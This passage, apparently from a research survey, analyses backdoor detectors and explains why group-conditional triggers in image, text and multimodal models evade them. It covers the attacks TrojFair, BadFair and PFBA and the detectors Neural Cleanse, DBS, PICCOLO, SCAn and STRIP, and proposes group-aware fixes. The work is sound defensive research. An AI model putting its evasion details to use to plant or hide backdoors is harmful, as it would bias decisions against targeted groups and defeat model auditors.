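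Words are discrete, so a text detector can't adjust them gradually as it searches for a trigger. BadFair's trigger search has the same problem. PICCOLO and DBS, two detectors from overlapping teams, avoid it by replacing each unknown trigger word or token with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, as Tao and colleagues explain. The weights can change gradually, but the best mixture may not correspond to any real word.

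DBS comes from Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*. It computes the weight of each token from an adjustable score w and a temperature T:

weight of token j = exp(wⱼ / T) / Σₖ exp(wₖ / T)

A high temperature spreads the weight over many tokens, which makes the search easier, while a low temperature concentrates it on one. DBS lowers the temperature as long as the loss stays small. When the loss gets too large, it raises the temperature and adds random noise to the scores. It flags the model if the final loss is below a threshold, which the defender sets using models known to be clean or backdoored. On three language tasks, DBS classified 90% to 95% of the test models correctly.

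Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *PICCOLO*, search for whole words from a list of about 7,000 common ones. Their method does not have to recover the complete trigger. It collects likely trigger words and tests whether they push clean sentences into the target class. If they do not, it measures how closely the model's decision depends on the presence of each word:

discriminativity of a word = θ · I

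The vector θ contains the weights of a linear classifier trained to detect the word from the model's internal representation of a sentence. The vector I measures how much each part of that representation influences the model's decision. A high product of the two means the model bases its decision on much the same information as the linear classifier. In tests on 3,839 models, PICCOLO achieved an area under the ROC curve of about 0.9, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

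### Why a group-conditional trigger escapes

Neural Cleanse and DBS both look for one small pattern that moves nearly all inputs into the target class, and PICCOLO starts with a similar search. When the trigger is group-conditional, its success depends on who is in the defender's sample. If a share q of the sample belongs to the target group, then:

success rate of the true trigger = q × T-ASR + (1 − q) × NT-ASR

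The next table applies this to three of the published attacks.

| Target group's share of the sample | TrojFair, FairFace (ResNet-18) | TrojFair, ISIC (ResNet-18) | BadFair, Jigsaw (RoBERTa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29.6% | 12.7% | 28.7% |
| 25% | 40.8% | 25.4% | 39.1% |
| 50% | 59.6% | 46.6% | 56.5% |
| 100% | 97.1% | 88.9% | 91.1% |

In an evenly mixed FairFace sample, even the attacker's own trigger succeeds on only about 60% of faces. If 14% of each group are real children whom the network still classifies correctly, the trigger changes the network's prediction for about 53% of the other faces.

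A search that requires 99% success has to reject this trigger, because a pattern that moves 99% of an evenly mixed sample must move at least 98% of the male faces. Anti-poisoning trained the network to ignore the trigger on most male faces, so the search needs a larger pattern that also works on them. Suppose this raises the smallest size in the invented example from 12 to 75. The median and the MAD stay the same, and the index falls from 5.9 to 1.7, below the threshold.

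The pattern might not have to grow that much. The network has learned to respond to the trigger on a female face, so the search could combine the trigger with features the network associates with women. Neither TrojFair nor BadFair measures the size of the reconstructed patterns.

DBS faces the same problem because it averages the loss over the sample. Suppose the true trigger raises the probability of the target class to 95% for half the texts and leaves it at 5% for the other half. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, or 0.05 for the first half and 3.00 for the second. The average, 1.52, is above both thresholds that Shen and colleagues used in tests on three advanced attacks (0.3 and 1), so DBS would miss this backdoor at either setting.

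Another of their experiments came close to testing this situation. To make backdoors harder to detect, they trained them with a less extreme loss on triggered inputs. At the strongest setting, the attack success rate fell to 43–53%, and DBS's accuracy fell to 55–65%. Shen and colleagues did not consider this a serious weakness, because such an attack no longer works well. But a group-conditional trigger can have the same average success rate and still work on nine in ten members of the target group.

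Xue and colleagues say the text detectors fail because BadFair undermines the linear separability that these detectors assume. This explanation only partly fits PICCOLO, because the model must still recognise the trigger words, so a linear classifier can probably detect them in its internal representation. However, the model now classifies a toxic comment as harmless only when the words and the group occur together, so its decision is much less like that of a word detector.

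A simple countermeasure would be to lower the required success rate from 99% to about 50%, which the defender could do without knowing anyone's group. Wang and colleagues found that detection of ordinary backdoors was not sensitive to this setting, but neither TrojFair nor BadFair reports trying a lower rate. Lowering it would help less when the target group is small. If women made up a tenth of the FairFace sample, the true trigger would succeed on only 30% of faces, and harmless patterns might do equally well.

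### What the unmodified detectors caught

For each of three attacks, Xue and colleagues trained 50 clean and 50 backdoored RoBERTa models on Jigsaw. They ran both text detectors with 20 clean comments per class.

| Attack | PICCOLO: backdoored / clean models flagged | DBS: backdoored / clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RIPPLES (rare words) | 49 / 2 | 50 / 1 |
| Sentence structure | 45 / 1 | 46 / 0 |
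| BadFair | 6 / 2 | 9 / 1 |

Both detectors missed more than 80% of the BadFair models. PICCOLO's result could be due to chance. If its eight alarms were unrelated to backdoors, at least six would still fall on backdoored models 13% of the time. For DBS, the corresponding probability is only 0.8%, so DBS probably detected some trace of the backdoor.

The group condition may not be the only reason for the low detection rates, because BadFair's optimised trigger could contain tokens that are missing from PICCOLO's word list. *CSO-LLM* (2026) does not test PICCOLO on the trigger "mb" because the list lacks it. Missing tokens are unlikely to be the main explanation, though, since DBS can search the model's whole vocabulary and did little better.

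BadFair's trigger also works slightly less often than the RIPPLES trigger, even in the target group. A better control would be an ordinary backdoor that uses BadFair's trigger words, so that only the group condition differs. Xue and colleagues do not report such a control or say how many of the 20 comments per class were about Jewish people.

The evidence for images is weaker. Zheng and colleagues write that Neural Cleanse and ABS "struggle" to detect TrojFair. ABS stimulates individual neurons and looks for any that push different inputs into the same class. The TrojFair paper reports no test results for either detector in its original form, so the claim rests on the argument about groups.

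### Searching within each group

Both teams also tried the obvious fix of searching for a trigger separately within each group and class. The TrojFair trigger on FairFace succeeds 97% of the time among women, so it should look much like an ordinary backdoor in a search limited to them.

They tested the modified detectors on 10 clean and 10 backdoored models per dataset. The last column gives the probability of getting at least as many right by tossing a coin for each model.

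| Detector and dataset | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | Correct | Coin does as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified Neural Cleanse, FairFace | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 20 | 59% |
| Modified Neural Cleanse, Fitzpatrick17k | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 12 of 20 | 25% |
| Modified Neural Cleanse, ISIC | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 of 20 | 59% |
| Modified PICCOLO, Jigsaw | Not reported | Not reported | 14 of 20 | 6% |

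Across the three image datasets, modified Neural Cleanse correctly classified 32 of 60 models as backdoored or clean. Random guessing would do at least as well 35% of the time. The method flagged 21 of the 30 backdoored models but also 19 of the 30 clean ones, so a flag was almost no evidence of a backdoor.

Modified PICCOLO's accuracy of 70% is more promising but still inconclusive. With 20 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 88%. Its improvement on the original PICCOLO, which classified 54% of models correctly in the larger test, could also be due to chance. A detector with a true accuracy of 70% would need a test on roughly 40 models to have an 80% chance of clearly outperforming random guessing. At a true accuracy of 60%, it would need about 150 models.

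It is surprising that modified Neural Cleanse did so badly, because Zheng and colleagues gave it the right attribute to search by. Part of the reason may be the number of searches. If pattern sizes in a clean model follow a normal distribution and the detector estimates their spread accurately, each search has a 2.3% chance of producing an index above 2 at the small end. The chance of at least one false alarm in k independent searches is then:

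1 − 0.977ᵏ

FairFace, with two genders and five age bands, requires 10 searches, which would falsely flag about 21% of clean models. ISIC, with the five age groups and eight diagnoses that Zheng and colleagues describe, would require 40, which would falsely flag about 60%. That estimate is close to the 7 in 10 they observed, but it assumes that they searched every age group and kept the threshold of 2. Raising the threshold to 3 would reduce the expected ISIC rate to about 5%, and all six backdoored networks in the original Neural Cleanse test exceeded 3.

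The calculation does not explain the six false alarms on FairFace. They may have occurred because the estimate of the spread is unreliable with so few searches. An unpoisoned network may also confuse one group with a particular class more easily than another, which would make some patterns naturally small.

The hits are also hard to interpret, because Zheng and colleagues do not report whether the detector identified the correct group and class. With so many false alarms on clean models, it may have flagged some backdoored models for the wrong reason. Running the modified detector on ordinary backdoors would show whether the problem lies in the modification or in TrojFair. Detection may still be possible, since the undetectability theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues does not cover attacks that only poison data.

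### Choosing the groups

Zheng and colleagues assume that the defender knows the sensitive attribute, such as gender, but not which group the attacker chose. A defender who searched by gender could miss a backdoor against one age group or religion. The defender also needs group labels for the clean inputs, which for BadFair means knowing which groups each comment mentions.

The defender can still find the trigger without knowing the exact target group, because a trigger that works on nearly all women should also work on most smaller groups of women. The defender can divide people by several attributes at once and search each combination. FairFace has two genders and seven racial categories, which make 14 combinations. With five age bands as classes, this requires 70 searches instead of five.

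Computing time would be modest. Wang and colleagues needed an average of 14.6 seconds per class for a face-recognition network, and at that speed 70 searches would take 17 minutes. False alarms are a bigger obstacle. By the formula above, 70 searches with a threshold of 2 would flag about 80% of clean models. Small groups also leave fewer images for each search, so a pattern may work on those few people by chance.

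Wang and colleagues discuss "partial" backdoors, which work only on inputs from certain source classes. To find them with Neural Cleanse, the defender has to search every pair of source and target classes. Wang and colleagues did this successfully on a digit classifier with a backdoor for one pair, but the search takes much longer for classifiers with many classes. Their face network had 1,283 classes and therefore about 1.6 million pairs, which would take roughly nine months at 14.6 seconds each. They suggest a divide-and-conquer search to reduce the time but leave its evaluation to later work. Tang and colleagues proposed a different detector for these source-specific backdoors, called SCAn.

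### TrojAI and newer detectors

The largest body of evidence on backdoor detection comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. In their final report of January 2026, Reese and colleagues describe trigger inversion as arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew larger.

Some of TrojAI's image triggers worked only on one source class. The organisers taught this condition by using anti-poisoning on images from the other classes. Other triggers worked only in a certain position or colour. None of these conditions involved a demographic group. This matters because a labelled test set includes each image's class but may not include the person's group.

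False alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI. A poorly trained network that regularly confuses two classes can look as if it has a backdoor. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022) report in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* that existing scanners could wrongly flag hundreds of clean models in three rounds of the competition. Their method removed 78% to 100% of these false alarms but increased missed backdoors by up to 30%. Such a filter might help group-aware searches, but Zheng and colleagues and Xue and colleagues did not test one.

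In weight analysis, the other main approach in TrojAI, the defender trains a classifier to distinguish clean from backdoored models by their weights. This does not depend on finding a pattern that changes the prediction for nearly all inputs. For example, *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) uses 100 models, half of them poisoned, and summarizes each layer by the minimum, maximum, median, average and standard deviation of its weights. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) presents another detector that needs neither the trigger nor the model's outputs.

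According to Reese and colleagues, weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when the defender has suitable reference models, but it is much less effective on large, complex models. It might detect a group-conditional backdoor if the poisoning leaves a recognisable trace in the weights, but the defender would probably have to include such backdoors in the detector's training examples. TrojFair and BadFair do not test this approach.

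Triggers are even harder to reconstruct in large language models. Reese and colleagues call the security of these models an unsolved problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. Even fixed phrases can be difficult to recover. *CSO-LLM*, published in June 2026, tested PICCOLO on two newer families of language models, Qwen3 and Flan-T5, with triggers such as "Tell me seriously". In the additional results for trigger inversion, PICCOLO scored at most 6 out of 30. These tests used film reviews and a Yahoo dataset, with no demographic condition on the trigger.

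## Defences that inspect training data, activations and live inputs

A defender can find a backdoor without reconstructing the trigger. Poisoned examples can stand out in the training data, the backdoor can produce unusual patterns in the network's activations (the values its neurons compute), and the deployed model can respond oddly to triggered inputs. Many defences that look for these signs assume that the trigger alone determines the model's answer. This is true of an ordinary backdoor, but a group-conditional trigger works only in combination with the person's features.

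Luo and Shu tested two such defences on PFBA, their backdoor for multimodal models. More detailed evidence comes from source-specific backdoors, which work only on inputs from a chosen class, such as one kind of traffic sign.

### Cover images

Tang and colleagues (USENIX Security 2021) poisoned GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs in 43 classes, with two kinds of images. Attack images came from one source class and had the trigger and the target class's label. Cover images came from other classes and had the same trigger but kept their correct labels. TrojFair's anti-poisoning likewise adds the trigger to images of the non-target group and keeps their correct labels.

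A few cover images were enough to confine the trigger's effect mostly to the source class. With attack images making up 2% of the training set and cover images only 0.1% (about 40 pictures), the trigger moved 97.0% of signs from the source class to the target class, but only 12.1% of other signs. With ten times as many cover images, the figures were 98.0% and 4.7%. TrojFair's NT-ASR on faces was still 35.34% after anti-poisoning, although it used far more correctly labelled triggered images. Real children account for part of that figure. It is probably also higher because a traffic-sign network has to learn to distinguish the classes anyway, whereas an age classifier isn't trained on gender labels.

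Cover images also change a triggered image's representation, the list of numbers that the network's second-to-last layer computes for it. Without cover images, the representations of triggered signs formed a cluster separate from those of real members of the target class. The trigger worked almost regardless of the picture. When Tang and colleagues put it on random images that belonged to no class, the network chose the target class at least 98.7% of the time. With cover images, the representations of triggered signs mingled with those of the target class in a two-dimensional projection.

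### How earlier defences fared

Tang and colleagues tested several defences on ordinary and source-specific backdoors. Besides Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs triggers, they included three that look at images or representations:

- Activation Clustering divides the representations in each class into two clusters and checks how cleanly they separate.
- SentiNet cuts out the part of an image that most affects the answer, pastes it onto other images and checks whether their labels change too.
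- STRIP, by Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), blends an incoming image with others and checks whether the answer stays the same.

The table shows the false-alarm rate of each defence when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the poisoned classes or triggered images. Random guessing would give a false-alarm rate of 95%. Tang and colleagues developed one of the detectors, SCAn, themselves.

| Defence | Judges | Traffic signs (ordinary / source-specific) | CIFAR-10 (ordinary / source-specific) |
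|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Classes | 9.4% / 95.3% | 5.36% / 92.5% |
| Activation Clustering | Classes | 0% / 77.5% | 0% / 21.1% |
| SentiNet | Images | 0.08% / 82.6% | 0% / 85.9% |
| STRIP | Images | 1.82% / 75.4% | 0% / 21.6% |
| SCAn, whole dataset | Classes | 0% / 0.15% | 0% / 0% |
| SCAn, live inputs | Images | 0.20% / 0.32% | 0.19% / 0.47% |

At its usual threshold of 2, Neural Cleanse flagged 6.5% of the target classes and 5.4% of the other classes in 1,376 backdoored traffic-sign models, so it barely distinguished between them. SentiNet failed even though the researchers gave it the exact trigger instead of making it find the right part of the image. ABS, which looks for backdoors by stimulating neurons, had a false-alarm rate of 64.3% on source-specific backdoors in CIFAR-10 models. Zheng and colleagues say it also struggles with TrojFair.

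These figures may be too pessimistic about detecting a trigger aimed at a demographic group. If all 43 kinds of traffic sign are equally common, the source-specific trigger works on only about 7% of randomly chosen signs, whereas TrojFair's trigger puts about 60% of an evenly mixed sample of faces in the target class. Tang and colleagues separately tested five models without a source condition, and Neural Cleanse began to flag the trigger as an outlier once it worked on about half of all images. However, those models had not been trained to ignore the trigger on the other half, as they would be with anti-poisoning.

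### SCAn: one class, two populations

SCAn, short for statistical contamination analyser, looks for a class that contains two different populations. It assumes that a representation r is the sum of two parts:

r = μ + ε

The class part μ is the same for every image in a class. The variation part ε covers differences such as lighting, pose or facial expression. SCAn assumes that this variation follows the same distribution in every class, so the defender can learn it from all classes together and then apply it to a suspicious one. The detector works in five steps:

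1. Compute the representations of a small clean dataset and of the training set.
2. Use the clean dataset to estimate how much representations normally vary within a class and between classes.
3. Calculate the centre μ of each class in the training set.
4. Divide each class into the two subgroups that best explain its representations, with centres μ₁ and μ₂.
5. Test whether two centres fit the class much better than one.

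The score for a class is:

J = Σ [d(r, μ)² − d(r, μⱼ)²]

The sum runs over all images in the class, μⱼ is the centre of the subgroup that contains the image, and d is the distance measured relative to normal variation. Two centres always fit a little better than one. If representations were single numbers with a standard deviation of 1, splitting a clean class at its middle would add about 0.6 to J per image. A class of two equal populations whose centres were 4 apart would add about 4 per image.

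SCAn therefore compares the classes with one another. It converts each J into an outlier score J*, using the same formula as Neural Cleanse, and reports a class as poisoned if J* exceeds e² (about 7.39).

The detector still worked when the clean dataset was 0.3% as large as the whole collection, and when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images in each class were poisoned. Tang and colleagues spent a month searching for a trigger that would evade it. After 10,000 rounds of poisoning, training and testing, the target class's score had not fallen meaningfully.

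An attacker could instead plant many triggers for different classes, so that the poisoned classes no longer look unusual. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, SCAn began to miss some poisoned classes when there were eight triggers. On live inputs, it detects triggered images reliably only after processing about 50 of them.

### From a source class to a group in every class

Tang and colleagues tested SCAn on source classes, so its performance against attacks on a demographic group can only be inferred. It may work there because target-group poisoning also puts two populations in one class. In the earlier example of 1,000 female and 1,000 male faces, with a poisoning ratio of 15% and "0 to 9 years" as the target class, that class contains 280 real children and 129 older female faces with the trigger, so nearly a third of its images are mislabelled.

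One difficulty is that TrojFair puts triggers in every class. In the main tests by Tang and colleagues, the cover images came from two of the 43 traffic-sign classes or three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so most classes had no triggers. TrojFair's anti-poisoning puts the trigger on male faces in every age band. If the trigger shifts the representations of these faces even when the model still classifies them correctly, every class has two populations and the target class stands out less.

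The groups are another source of variation, because each age band contains both women and men. This should raise all the scores by a similar amount if the mix is similar in every class. The mix might differ between classes in medical data, where some diseases mainly affect older patients. Tang and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem with face recognition, where each class is one person. People with both baby and adult photographs had higher scores than other unpoisoned classes, though still well below the poisoned ones.

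SCAn's outlier test, like Neural Cleanse's, cannot work with only two classes, because J* is then always 0.67. BadFair's filter for toxic comments is one such case. A defender could compare the raw J scores instead, as Tang and colleagues did when they tested a different attack on a classifier that distinguishes dogs from fish. They evaluated SCAn only on images but expect the approach to extend to other data.

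A defender with group labels could avoid several of these problems by running the test within each group. In the example, 129 of the 269 female faces labelled "0 to 9" (48%) have false labels, while none of the male faces in that class do. A much higher J per image among the female faces than among the male faces would be suspicious, even without another class for comparison. At a poisoning ratio of 1%, however, only about 6% of the female faces in the class would have false labels, so the second population would be harder to see.

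### Later work on source-specific backdoors

Researchers kept finding that detectors assumed a universal trigger. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) notes that several defences meant to handle source-specific backdoors still made this assumption, and names SCAn as the method designed for such backdoors. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) says that earlier methods for inspecting trained models maximise the average probability of one class over clean samples from all the others. This average can hide a source-specific trigger, just as DBS's average loss can hide a group-conditional one.

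Detection is much easier when the source class is known, so experiments that assume this knowledge can overstate a detector's performance. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) evaluates the detector SmoothInv using only images from the source class. It notes that a real defender would not know this class, so the search would take much more computing.

### STRIP and other checks on live inputs

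STRIP (strong intentional perturbation) works because an ordinary trigger still takes effect when the rest of the image is heavily changed. In one example, Gao and colleagues trained a digit classifier to classify every digit with the trigger as a 7. They then blended a picture of an 8 with pictures of other digits. The classifier's output varied from blend to blend unless the 8 carried the trigger, in which case it was always 7.

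The detector measures this consistency with entropy. If the network gives class i the probability pᵢ, then:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when the network gives one class all the probability, and about 3.3 when it gives ten classes equal probability. To test an image, STRIP averages the entropy over many blends of the image with other images, and flags it if the average is too low. When Gao and colleagues set the threshold to reject 1% of clean images, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of triggered ones overall. On CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, it made no errors of either kind.

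A group-conditional trigger weakens this signal. When STRIP blends a triggered photograph of a woman with one of a man, the network may no longer detect the features that activate the backdoor, in which case its predictions vary as they would for a clean photograph. This effect should be smaller for larger target groups. On FairFace, about half of the random blends with a triggered photograph of a woman would use another woman's photograph, whereas on average only one in 43 traffic signs comes from a given source class.

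The defender could also blend each photograph only with others from the same group. Tang and colleagues tried the equivalent for source classes by supplying STRIP with images from the correct class. The false-alarm rate fell from 75.4% to 54.2% on traffic signs and from 21.6% to 11.3% on CIFAR-10. Blending two images of the same kind of object still destroyed some of the features the backdoor needed.

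*SCALE-UP* (2023) multiplies the pixel values of the incoming image, rather than mixing in another image, and checks whether the prediction stays the same. In the paper's own test of source-specific backdoors on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, SCALE-UP outperformed all the defences it was compared with. Most of those also performed well, and only STRIP failed, because it needs a trigger that works across many images. This result is more encouraging than that of Tang and colleagues, though it also concerns classes rather than groups. A brighter photograph of a woman still shows a woman, so the group condition should interfere less with this method than with blending.

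Even a perfect detector would leave a fairness problem if it only rejected triggered inputs. In TrojFair's medical example, the rejected images belong to the patients the attacker wanted to harm, who still need a diagnosis. The system would have to send their images to a doctor or remove the trigger.

*Beyond Small Patches* (2026) takes the second approach with a defence called TRIM. It divides an image into regions, replaces parts of it using image-generation methods, and looks for the region causing the model's anomalous behaviour. It then repairs only that region. TRIM needs neither clean samples nor access to the model's weights. In principle, the group condition matters less for TRIM, because it can compare the model's answers for the same woman with and without the suspicious region. PFBA's trigger would be harder to handle because it covers the whole image.

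Defenders can also repair activations instead of pixels. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes BadActs, which learns the normal range of each neuron's activation and moves abnormal values back towards it. A defender would need to learn these ranges from clean examples of every group, because values that are rare overall may be normal in a small group.

### Spectral signatures and fine-pruning

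Spectral signatures filters training data by projecting the representations in each class onto the directions in which they vary most and looking for outliers. Tang and colleagues describe it as a special version of Activation Clustering and say that both fail against source-specific backdoors for the same reason, but they give no figures for spectral signatures.

The method assumes that the trigger causes much of the variation within a class. If the network also uses gender to decide whether to respond to the trigger, the strongest variation may come from gender, age or lighting instead. The filter could then remove unusual but correctly labelled examples and leave many poisoned ones in place. If the removed examples came mostly from a small group of people, the cleaned training set would represent that group less well.

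Fine-pruning repairs a trained network. The defender removes neurons that are dormant on clean inputs until accuracy on a separate dataset falls below a chosen limit, then trains the network further to recover accuracy. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023) explains that this can work because backdoors reside mainly in specific neurons. For example, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters in their digit classifier that apparently responded only to the trigger.

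Making a backdoor depend on group membership may do little to protect it from fine-pruning. The neurons that recognise the group also respond to ordinary photographs, so pruning would leave them in place. But the network must also recognise the trigger, and if separate neurons do this, removing them would disable the backdoor for everyone. An optimised trigger could protect the backdoor better if it activated features that also occur in clean images.

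Tang and colleagues tried two other repair methods on CIFAR-10 models with source-specific backdoors, and both did little. Cleaning up the model with a generative network reduced the attack success rate from 76% to 74%, and fine-tuning it on noisy data reduced the rate from 98% to 92%.

### The defence tests on PFBA

Luo and Shu applied spectral signatures and fine-pruning to PFBA at release and after each of two rounds of further training. At release, spectral signatures lowered T-ASR from 63.7% to 57.7%. The table shows the results after the second round, with 30% pruning.

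| Defence | T-ASR | Triggered gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 14.6 |
| Spectral signatures | 89.6% | 16.1 |
| Fine-pruning | 76.6% | 5.7 |

Luo and Shu do not state which model or dataset they used. The undefended gap of 14.6 points rules out their main experiment with LLaVA on HAM10000, where the gap at this stage was between 27.55 and 32.95 points. It falls within the range for LLaVA on the chest X-rays of CheXpert (13.67 to 15.25), but it matches none of the third-stage values in their main results for any model or dataset.

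The spectral signatures defence hardly helped. With it, the gap rose from 7.7 points at release to 16.1 at the third stage, slightly more than without any defence. Luo and Shu conclude that the filter removes some poisoned examples but leaves the backdoor's structure intact.

However, the test doesn't fit PFBA's threat model, in which users download only a finished checkpoint and so never receive the poisoned examples that the filter is supposed to remove. If Luo and Shu also filtered poisoned data at the later stages, this would strengthen the suspicion that they poisoned the users' rounds of training too.

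Fine-pruning suits the scenario better because it needs only the model and some clean data. It cut the triggered gap by 61%, but the model still assigned more than three quarters of the target group to the target class when the trigger was present. The gap can shrink because the target group is classified more accurately or because everyone else is classified less accurately, and these two figures do not show which happened.

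The high T-ASR also suggests that the backdoor was not very selective before pruning. With a T-ASR of 94.8%, the target group's accuracy can be at most 5.2% plus the share of its members who truly belong in the target class. The other group's accuracy differed by only 14.6 points. Unless the target class was very common, the trigger must have eliminated most correct predictions in both groups.

The remaining gap of 5.7 points may not reflect a backdoor, because with 250 people per group the margin of error can be as high as nine points. Luo and Shu attribute the backdoor's survival to its structure in the intermediate layers, which does not depend on a few dedicated neurons. Running the same defences on TrojFair and on an ordinary backdoor in the same model would test this explanation.

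### The trace in the training data

Target-group poisoning and anti-poisoning leave a distinctive pattern in the data, where the same feature predicts the target class in one group but not in the other. The next table shows this pattern for the example with 2,000 faces by counting those labelled "0 to 9".

| Group | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 150 of 150 (100%) | 119 of 850 (14%) |
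| Male | 21 of 150 (14%) | 119 of 850 (14%) |

For any feature, a defender could calculate how much it raises the share of a label in each group, and then subtract one increase from the other:

difference between groups = (100 − 14) − (14 − 14) = 86 points

This pattern can be obvious even when the attacker alters few images. At a poisoning ratio of 1%, only ten female faces in the example would carry the trigger, but all ten would have the label "0 to 9". If the feature had nothing to do with age, the chance of all ten having that label would be about three in a billion.

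The trace is weaker when the target class is already common. Suppose 85% of comments about every group are harmless, and BadFair's attacker relabels triggered comments about Jewish people as harmless. The trigger then raises the share of harmless labels in the target group by only 15 points, from 85% to 100%. If half the triggered comments were about other groups, a defender who ignored the groups would see a rise of only 7.5 points.

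Text is easier to inspect than images because a program can count every word or token in the dataset. In images, the defender first has to decide what counts as a feature. A program could look for an identical patch in the same corner of many photographs, but a faint pattern blended into the whole image would be harder to isolate. The attacker can also vary the trigger. *CASSOCK* (2022), for example, uses triggers of different transparency in the poisoned and cover images of a source-specific attack.

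The defender also needs group labels for the training data. The test would raise false alarms because some features have different meanings in different groups. For example, a word can be an insult in comments about one group and harmless in comments about another. The test would therefore produce a list of suspicious features for a person to examine, rather than proof of poisoning.

According to *Backdoor Attack with Sparse and Invisible Trigger* (2023), filters for training data either look for differences in representations or try to reconstruct the trigger. Neither approach directly compares how a feature relates to the label in different groups. SCAn comes close because it looks for two populations with the same label, but it does not use group labels. Adding group labels would allow both tests to run on the data that TrojFair and BadFair poison.
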